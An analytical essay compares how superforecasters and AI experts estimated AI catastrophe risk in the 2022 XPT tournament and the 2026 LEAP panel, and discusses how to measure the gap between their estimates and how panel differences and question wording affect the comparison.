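# Did Large Language Models Narrow the Gap Between Argument-Based and Base-Rate Estimates of AI Risk?

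## Two ways of estimating AI risk, and what a narrowing gap would look like

Forecasts of AI risk are the probabilities people assign to large-scale harm from artificial intelligence, usually by a fixed date such as 2100. Forecasts most often cover two kinds of harm, AI catastrophe and existential catastrophe. An AI catastrophe is an AI-caused event that kills more than 10% of living people within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, though studies differ on the details.

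The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its participants included experts on AI and other dangers, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or two. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, against about 2% for the superforecasters. One explanation is that superforecasters tend to reason from how often similar things have happened, while people worried about AI tend to reason from theoretical arguments about how it could go wrong. A month after the tournament closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave people a concrete system to refer to when arguing about AI risk.

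### Counting cases and chaining premises

Base-rate reasoning, also called taking the outside view, estimates how likely an event is from how often it happened in similar cases, known as a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of crashing from how often similar drivers crashed. For an AI catastrophe, a forecaster might count major technologies and ask how many of them killed a tenth of humanity. If none of 100 technologies did, the observed frequency is zero, which is too confident as a forecast, so the forecaster needs a rule for events that have not happened yet. The classic rule is Laplace's law of succession: after *n* trials without an event, the probability that it happens on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for 100 technologies and about 0.1% for 1,000.

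Counting years instead of technologies changes the answer greatly. Between 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field, and 2022, 66 years passed without an AI catastrophe. Laplace's law then puts the chance of at least one in the 78 years up to 2100 at 78/145, or 54%. But this treats every year as an equal trial, and a year of 1960s software was hardly a trial. Davidson's semi-informative priors, a 2021 method for forecasting when AI will reach human-level generality, requires the forecaster to choose explicitly a probability for the first trial and what counts as an independent attempt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the method generally gives later dates than models built on technical trends, though some settings shrink the difference considerably.

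The outside view works well for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use asteroids to show what AI forecasts lack. They consider the reference classes people have proposed for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and conclude that none of them bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the mistake of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". A defender of base rates can answer that most of the many unprecedented disasters people have predicted never happened, and that this record is itself a base rate.

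Argument-driven reasoning goes through the steps by which the harm would come about. The model case is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the worry into six premises about the world by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
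2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

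Carlsmith gave the first four premises 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 13.5%. The last two lower the product to roughly 5%. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He was not estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe as defined above, since humanity could lose control of its future without a tenth of people dying. He also considered only disasters caused by power-seeking systems.

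He was also wary of his own method, because the probabilities are subjective, the claims are imprecise, and the argument has many steps. Each added step lowers the product of the probabilities, even when every step looks likely. The estimate will be too low if a forecaster forgets to assume the earlier premises when judging a later one, and too high if the forecaster overlooks ways a premise could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using deduction at all, because it needs a model of the world that both sides trust, and they think nobody has one for AI.

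In practice the two methods overlap. In a 2023 follow-up to the XPT that brought skeptics and concerned experts together, the skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned experts relied on the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both are generalisations from history, though the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) presents them as different worldviews. Carlsmith discusses a related argument about humans and chimpanzees and finds it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Humans can also shape the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

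### The disposition hypothesis

The institute also noticed that the concerned participants put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics said real-world demonstrations would change their minds. The disposition hypothesis is the more general claim that people differ in how much they trust abstract argument, and that this difference explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. The institute left open whether the same split would appear in debates on other subjects.

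If the hypothesis is right, concrete evidence should move the base-rate reasoners up, because it gives them something better than theory. Argument-driven forecasters already expected it and should more or less hold steady. Since the XPT closed on 31 October 2022, the main candidates for such evidence have been:

- **November 2022:** ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model and open to the public.
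- **March 2023:** GPT-4, OpenAI's much stronger successor model.
- **From late 2024:** reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer.
- **2025 and 2026:** agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision.

Carlsmith's premises show why the same news could move one person's estimate much more than another's. If new systems made his first premise certain and changed nothing else, his original estimate of 5% would rise to about 8%. Someone who agreed with him on every later premise but gave the first only a 5% chance would go from about 0.4% to the same 8%, a twentyfold rise.

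The skeptics of 2023 did not fit this picture very well, at least for the long run. They put a 90% chance on AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group put 88%. But the skeptics' final median for an existential catastrophe by the same date was 0.12%, compared with 20% for the concerned group. Better language models therefore mostly confirmed a step that the skeptics had already granted. Evidence would raise the skeptics' estimates only if it bore on how soon such systems arrive, whether they seek power, or how well societies respond. Some evidence could also lower estimates, because someone who estimates risk from past cases would count each year of mass use without a catastrophe as one more uneventful trial.

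### Timelines, effects and catastrophe

AI forecasts cover three quantities that can change separately: the date at which AI reaches some level of ability (a timeline), the size of its effects on the world, and the probability of catastrophe. Someone can therefore change their forecasts without changing their view of the danger.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the XPT's results in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). The two groups gave fairly similar timelines for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities. The experts expected it in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. They disagreed much more about AI's effects. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters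 gave 2% to 3%. Karger saw this as a mechanism behind the disagreement about risk, since someone can expect impressive AI systems and still think that firms and regulators will absorb them gradually. He and his colleagues also found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had given similar answers to the short-run questions.

A skeptic could therefore bring their timeline forward by twenty years without changing their estimate of catastrophe. Timelines should matter in one way, though, because the skeptics of 2023 thought serious harm from AI was quite likely over the next thousand years and placed much of it after 2100. A skeptic who comes to expect everything sooner should move some of that risk to before 2100.

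### Three measures of a gap

Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster puts it at 20%. Some years later, the skeptic's estimate has risen to 1% and the forecaster's has not changed. Whether the gap has narrowed much depends on how one measures it.

| Measure | Before (0.1% and 20%) | After (1% and 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 19.9 | 19 |
| Ratio | 200 | 20 |
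| Difference in log-odds | about 5.5 | about 3.2 |

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25, or one to four. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are −6.9 for a probability of 0.1%, −4.6 for 1%, and −1.4 for 20%.

Karger thinks that whether to measure the gap in percentage points or ratios depends on how the estimates will be used. Ratios matter when someone multiplies a probability by the damage a disaster would do, because 3% gives an answer ten times as large as 0.3%. Someone who wants to push a risk below a threshold such as 5% needs to know the absolute level.

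Log-odds are the natural scale for evidence because each piece of evidence adds to them. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it is not, and multiplying the odds means adding on the log scale. If both forecasters in the example see the same event and agree that its likelihood ratio is ten, the skeptic goes from 0.1% to about 1%, and the concerned forecaster goes from 20% to 71%. Their log-odds gap stays at 5.5, while the gap in percentage points grows from 19.9 to about 70. The log-odds gap shrinks only if they interpret the event differently, as the disposition hypothesis supposes, with the skeptic treating it as new information and the concerned forecaster treating it as something already allowed for.

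In the XPT, how much the gap narrowed depends on how it is measured. At the start, superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.5% and AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap in percentage points fell by more than half, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8, and the log-odds gap from 2.5 to 2.1. The experts accounted for all of the narrowing, because the superforecasters also lowered their estimate.

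The weakness of ratios and log-odds is that people are bad at telling tiny probabilities apart. Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public about extinction from AI by 2100 and got a median of 2%. After the team showed the same people the true odds of some rare events and asked again, the median dropped to one in 30 million. That is a change of two percentage points and a factor of 600,000, with no new information about AI. A track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never goes below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart. So when a skeptic moves from 0.1% to 1%, the number alone is not enough to tell whether the skeptic's view has changed or only their way of writing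 down "very unlikely".

### Following people or comparing samples

A matched panel compares the same people's answers to the same question at two dates, while a repeated cross-section compares different samples at different dates, so its median can jump even if nobody has changed their mind. If 60 of 100 respondents say 1% and 40 say 10%, the median is 1%. If the next sample has 40 people who say 1% and 60 who say 10%, the median is 10%.

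In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report identical surveys given before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They matched the answers of 89 people, so they could see who changed their estimates, which two unmatched samples could not have shown. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The newcomers changed their estimates after a talk and a discussion, with no new demonstration of what AI can do. The surveys covered a single event, and the attendees had chosen to come.

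Karger called dropout a big problem for measuring changes of belief in the XPT, because many more experts than superforecasters quit. If those who quit would have changed their views by a different amount than those who stayed, the remaining participants' answers misrepresent how much the original group's beliefs would have changed.

### What the labels stand for

Hardly any study measures whether a person reasons from arguments or from base rates. Studies instead record whether the person is a superforecaster or an expert, which is only a proxy. Karger calls "expert" an amorphous concept and describes the tournament's experts as a convenience sample. About 42% of those experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. Readers quoted those shares in comments on the Forecasting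 Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). One commenter also pointed out that several forecasters and groups with outstanding recent records give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The skeptical side in the 2023 study included two domain experts.

The tournament's discussions also don't fit the two labels neatly. Karger recalls experts saying they had taken their numbers from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. An expert who borrows a number from Ord is deferring to his argument rather than being persuaded by it step by step. The superforecasters did not all rely on base rates, either. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the written rationales and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

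The groups also differ in ways unrelated to their trust in argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field, who traces part of the disagreement among experts to unequal exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

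## Catastrophe estimates in the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel

The XPT recorded what superforecasters and experts thought about AI risk in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question about AI catastrophe to a different panel. The 2026 experts gave lower estimates than the 2022 experts, but the panels differ in so many ways that the difference could have arisen without anyone changing their mind. The institute's summary of the 2026 results also omits the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe, which would show most directly whether the skeptics' views have changed.

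### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, along with written rationales. The write-up lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered its AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped. Two analysts reviewed applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert in which field, and a third settled disagreements.

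Prizes for good rationales encouraged participants to argue well. Accuracy was harder to reward, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how well they predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. People who do well at this also tend to do well on short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether they do well on long-range ones.

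For each danger, as Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris, the tournament had one question about catastrophe and another about extinction. The organisers counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. These were the final medians for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
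| Extinction from AI, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between the groups' estimates was largest in percentage points for catastrophe by 2100, at almost ten points, but largest as a ratio for 2030, when the experts' estimate was 35 times the superforecasters', compared with about six times for 2100. The larger ratio for 2030 makes sense if superforecasters assumed that the world changes slowly, because a catastrophe within eight years would require very rapid change. It also means that their near-term estimates had the most room to rise if ChatGPT and its successors changed their minds.

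The groups were closer on how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing the extinction median for 2100 by the catastrophe median gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These ratios are approximate, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Still, most of the disagreement about the century as a whole seems to have been about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

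The superforecasters considered AI important despite their low estimates. They estimated a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their estimate for AI, but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending on such dangers.

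Some teams defended low estimates in their rationales by arguing that models might stop improving as developers made them larger, and that people had often been wrong about when advanced AI would arrive. Others argued that, however capable AI became, killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach people in very remote places, and humans would defend themselves. Participants with high estimates answered that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and that it might need to succeed only once. ChatGPT was evidence that progress would continue, but it had little bearing on whether a hostile AI could kill people in remote places.

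The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates than the rest. In the top fifth of scorers, the median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% among 16 superforecasters and 3% among five AI experts. The experts' figure is only a quarter of the median for all AI experts. If people who predict others' forecasts well also predict the future well, the low estimates deserve extra weight. But superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Five experts are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

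### What superforecasters expected if advanced AI arrived

A forecaster can give a low estimate of AI risk because they doubt that advanced AI is coming, or because they doubt that it would kill people. Conditional forecasts help separate these two reasons. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction, assuming that a very capable kind of AI had arrived by 2070.

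The survey used two definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world about as much. Transformative AI meant a world in which output in some year exceeds 115% of the highest output of any earlier year. Hadshar compares the answers with the tournament forecasts of the same people:

| Probability of extinction | 78 superforecasters | 21 to 23 experts | Ratio |
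|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The ratio between the groups' estimates shrinks most when both groups assume a huge jump in economic output and consider the longer period, which adds another hundred years. Their estimates are then not far apart. This fits Karger's view that the groups disagreed more about what advanced AI would do to the economy than about when it would arrive.

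As Hadshar quotes it, the follow-up question asked for the probability of "human extinction" without specifying that AI had to be the cause. In the tournament itself, the median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among domain experts, the same medians that the two groups gave after assuming AGI. Respondents may well have been thinking only of AI, given the survey's subject, but the apparent fourfold rise among superforecasters could come partly or wholly from the wording. Counting every cause of extinction would also bring the two groups closer together, because they disagreed less about the other dangers.

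A second reason for doubt is that the rise is too large to fit the superforecasters' timeline. Their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060. If someone gives AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, assuming it arrives by then can at most double their estimate of extinction. This is because their unconditional estimate must already include at least half of the conditional one. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction more than quadrupled. The tournament defined advanced AI by a list of capabilities, while the follow-up required AI that replaces human labour, so the superforecasters may have thought AI that met the follow-up's definition was much less likely by 2070. Or they may have answered the two questions inconsistently.

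The survey is most reliable as an upper limit, because some of the 1% may have come from other causes. The median superforecaster who assumed AGI by 2070 put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about 1% or less. Doubts about whether AI would advance therefore cannot have been the only reason for superforecasters' low estimates.

### Four months without convergence

The institute paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues report that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. This could mean that the groups trusted different kinds of argument, or that the discussion was not very good.

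Several participants described the discussion in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said they had never really changed their mind in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up calls to examine assumptions properly. Another often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details of the question. This participant's team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous, and one initial forecast about pandemics took around 90 minutes. A third thought that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. These are only a few people's recollections, but they suggest that two groups with the same attitude to abstract argument might also have failed to persuade each other under these conditions. That makes the failure to converge weaker evidence of a deep difference in disposition.

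### The 2026 panel

The institute's later panel, LEAP, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's working paper, describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe on the scale used in the XPT.

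Respondents gave forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is at most a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The conditional medians below come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the unconditional medians from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), both by the Forecasting Research Institute.

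| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. In their rationales, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether it would lead to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill that many people.

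The experts also thought AI would be the largest part of the danger if it progressed rapidly. The institute divided each respondent's estimate for AI by their estimate for all global catastrophes by 2100. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Respondents with high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those with low shares thought the other dangers were substantial even without AI.

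### Superforecasters on smaller harms

The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Here the superforecasters' median estimate was higher than the experts', at 70% against 62%, and the public's was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 and an even chance that it comes by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

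This is evidence that superforecasters do expect some harm from AI, but it is compatible with base-rate reasoning. Industrial accidents, transport crashes and software failures happen often enough for a forecaster to count them, and AI is spreading into all of those settings. A forecaster only has to expect AI to cause a bad accident in the next 24 years. There is no such record for a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people. A forecaster could therefore use the same method to give 70% for the smaller harm and a tiny probability for the larger one.

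Someone who expects smaller disasters to act as warnings could even combine a high estimate for those disasters with a lower estimate for catastrophe. Both groups thought governments might act fairly soon. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Respondents who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. Those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces government action, and that governments tend to regulate how people use a technology after its release. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count as restricting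 an initial release because both models were already out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for the catastrophe question. The institute also used the experts' figures when it compared human estimates with those of AI models in September 2026. Without the superforecasters' medians to compare with their 2022 estimate of 2.13%, Wave 9 cannot show whether they have become more or less worried. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, does not help either, because the questions covered in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* concern AI's benefits.

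### Why the expert medians cannot be subtracted

The experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 5% in the 2022 tournament and 2% in the 2026 panel. For 2100, it was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026. Even when the 2026 experts assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans by 2030, their median for 2100 was 10%, still below what the 2022 experts had given without that assumption. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that experts became less worried as AI became far more capable, and that the gap with superforecasters narrowed because the experts' estimates fell.

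But the XPT experts and the LEAP panel are different people, and the institute recruited them differently. The 42% of XPT experts who had attended an effective altruism meetup were probably more likely than most to know and accept the arguments for AI risk. That figure covers experts on all the risks in the tournament, so the share among the 30 AI experts could have been higher or lower. LEAP's mix of computer scientists, economists and technologists may include fewer such people. The Forecasting Research Institute can follow LEAP's members over time, as it did in Wave 8 when it gathered their first updates for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but this doesn't connect the panel to the experts of 2022.

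The two groups of experts also differed on questions that were not specifically about AI. In 2022 the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 9%. The 2026 experts gave 10%, close to the earlier superforecasters. Part of the difference comes from estimates of AI risk, which count towards the total, and the 20% also includes answers from specialists in other dangers. Even so, XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war too, so a panel with fewer generally pessimistic people would also give lower estimates for AI.

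Economic growth is another example. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in Wave 10 expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. In 2022, without assuming anything about AI progress, the AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The probability for a single year should be lower than the probability for at least one year in eight decades, and the regions also differ. But the 2026 experts seem closer to the superforecasters of 2022, who expected the world to absorb AI gradually. The institute may have recruited a different sort of expert, or experts in general may have adopted this view. Distinguishing between these explanations would require answers from the same people at both dates.

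Dropout can move a median in the same way. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the XPT's experts dropped out, against 19% of its superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because spending months on a forecasting tournament is a much stranger choice for a specialist than for a superforecaster. If so, the experts' median was too high from the start, regardless of who dropped out later.

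Dropout can change a group's median substantially even when nobody revises a forecast. When Hadshar kept only the tournament forecasts of people who also answered the follow-up survey, the experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 3% to 2%. The superforecasters' median fell by about 40%, from 0.38% to 0.225%, because ten of the 88 were missing. Replacing an entire panel of experts could therefore easily turn 12% into 5%.

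The questions also differed. Wave 9 required AI to cause the catastrophe directly. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a virus that killed a billion people, one respondent might count that as an AI catastrophe, while another might blame the terrorists. A stricter reading of "caused" lowers the estimate even if the respondent is just as worried. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with wording before. According to a comment on its post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised the post and its report after the blogger titotal explained an error about a question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

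XPT participants also spent up to four months discussing their forecasts, while the median respondent to a LEAP survey took 44 minutes, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. More thought might have raised or lowered the estimates. The XPT experts' median for extinction from AI halved during the tournament, so a short survey on its own would not obviously produce lower numbers.

The experts' median estimate for 2030 barely changed, from 0.35% in 2022 to 0.3% in 2026, but the 2022 forecast covered a little over eight years and the 2026 forecast about four and a half. If the yearly risk had stayed constant, the estimate should have fallen to about 0.2%. The 2026 experts therefore gave a yearly risk through 2030 about one and a half times as high as the 2022 experts did, though they gave a lower yearly risk over the longer horizons. This pattern could mean that people moved some of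 the risk forward in time, but it could also result from rounding and from comparing two unrelated samples.

### Estimating very small probabilities

The figures for 2030 are so small that it is hard to know what respondents meant by them. The superforecasters' 0.01% for a catastrophe is one in 10,000, and their 0.0001% for extinction is one in a million. Hardly anyone has practice telling such small probabilities apart. In the institute's experiment on the public, the median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million, and it is unclear whether the XPT's participants would have shifted in the same way.

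An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought changing the format would probably have had a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A commenter agreed but noted that the public's estimate had dropped by six orders of magnitude. If changing the format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the effect would still be smaller than it was for the public, but the tournament's results would look completely different.

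It isn't clear which part of the experiment caused the drop. The commenter blamed the format, arguing that people usually see percentages in contexts such as elections, where probabilities run from about 5% to 95%, and odds in contexts such as lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may therefore answer 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. A second reader blamed the examples the researchers had shown people, because a list of very rare events leads people to give very small answers. This reader proposed testing the two explanations separately by showing one group rare events in percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another group common events in odds, such as one in six for the roll of a die.

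This affects the gap more when it is measured in log-odds than in percentage points. If a superforecaster who wrote 0.01% in 2022 wrote 0.1% today, the gap with the experts would shrink by 2.3 in log-odds but by only 0.09 percentage points. In log-odds, that is the same change as from 1% to about 9%. A slight change in how people fill in a form could move an answer from 0.01% to 0.1%, but probably not from 1% to 9%. The estimates for 2050 and 2100 are larger, so this problem affects them less, although the public's 2% shows that even an estimate of that size can be unstable among people who have not thought much about the question.

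### Are the 2022 superforecaster figures out of date?

Some readers object to treating the XPT as a guide to what superforecasters think now. The participants made their forecasts before most people had used a large language model, and much of what they were uncertain about has since been settled. This objection is reasonable for forecasts that depended on AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts that had come due, it found that respondents had underestimated AI progress, "especially superforecasters" (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*). Anyone who gave a low estimate of risk because they expected slow AI progress has reason to revise it.

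But this doesn't show how far the estimate should rise. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 still put extinction by 2100 at only about 1%. Watching real systems improve for four years might affect people more than imagining them for a survey did. But the 2026 experts had watched those systems, and their medians were still lower than those of the 2022 experts, so knowing what AI can now do evidently doesn't push every group's estimate above 2022 levels. This is weak evidence about superforecasters, however, because they started much lower and had more room to rise. The 2026 experts' median of 5% for 2100 is still more than twice what the superforecasters gave in 2022.

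Forecasts by AI models offer some indirect evidence. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Two months later the institute launched a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models, which at the time were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is almost six times the superforecasters' estimate from 2022 and almost identical to the AI experts' estimate.

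These models' forecasts are weak evidence of what superforecasters would now say, even if the models forecast about as well as superforecasters and have information about events after 2022. Their training text includes years of argument about AI risk, so they may be repeating published estimates. Their forecasts for 2050 also varied considerably, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. As with superforecasters, a model's good record on questions that resolve soon may not mean that its forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

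The 2022 figures are therefore a poor guide to what superforecasters believe in 2026, but they are the only baseline for measuring whether their views have changed. A proper test would require asking the XPT's superforecasters the same question again, in the same words.

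## How far AI progress surprised each group

How far the superforecasters should have revised their 2022 estimates depends partly on how much the new models surprised them. Someone who had expected an AI system to win a mathematics medal by 2025 learned little when one did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probabilities XPT participants gave certain outcomes before they happened, which can be used to measure the surprise.

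By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to carbon capture. It highlighted four results in AI. Three are language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in school, university and professional subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth is AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

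| Probability given in 2022 to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups. The superforecasters' 2.3% is roughly the chance of a coin landing heads five or six times in a row, and the experts' 8.6% is roughly the chance of three or four in a row. The experts gave each of the four outcomes less than an even chance, so they also had reason to revise their views, though less than the superforecasters did.

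Forecasters had some warning that scores could jump. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI test scores. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by 30 June 2022, but a result published that day, in the XPT's first month, was 50.3%. Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt 2023) compares them with those of the XPT's experts and superforecasters and of Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did best, and both were well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside their stated ranges about as often as they had said. A good one-year forecast was therefore possible in the summer of 2022. A review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy pooled the AI questions from a Metaculus tournament and found no overall bias towards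 slow or fast progress.

Across all 38 questions, the XPT's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who expects continuity will do well on such questions and badly on test scores that rise sharply.

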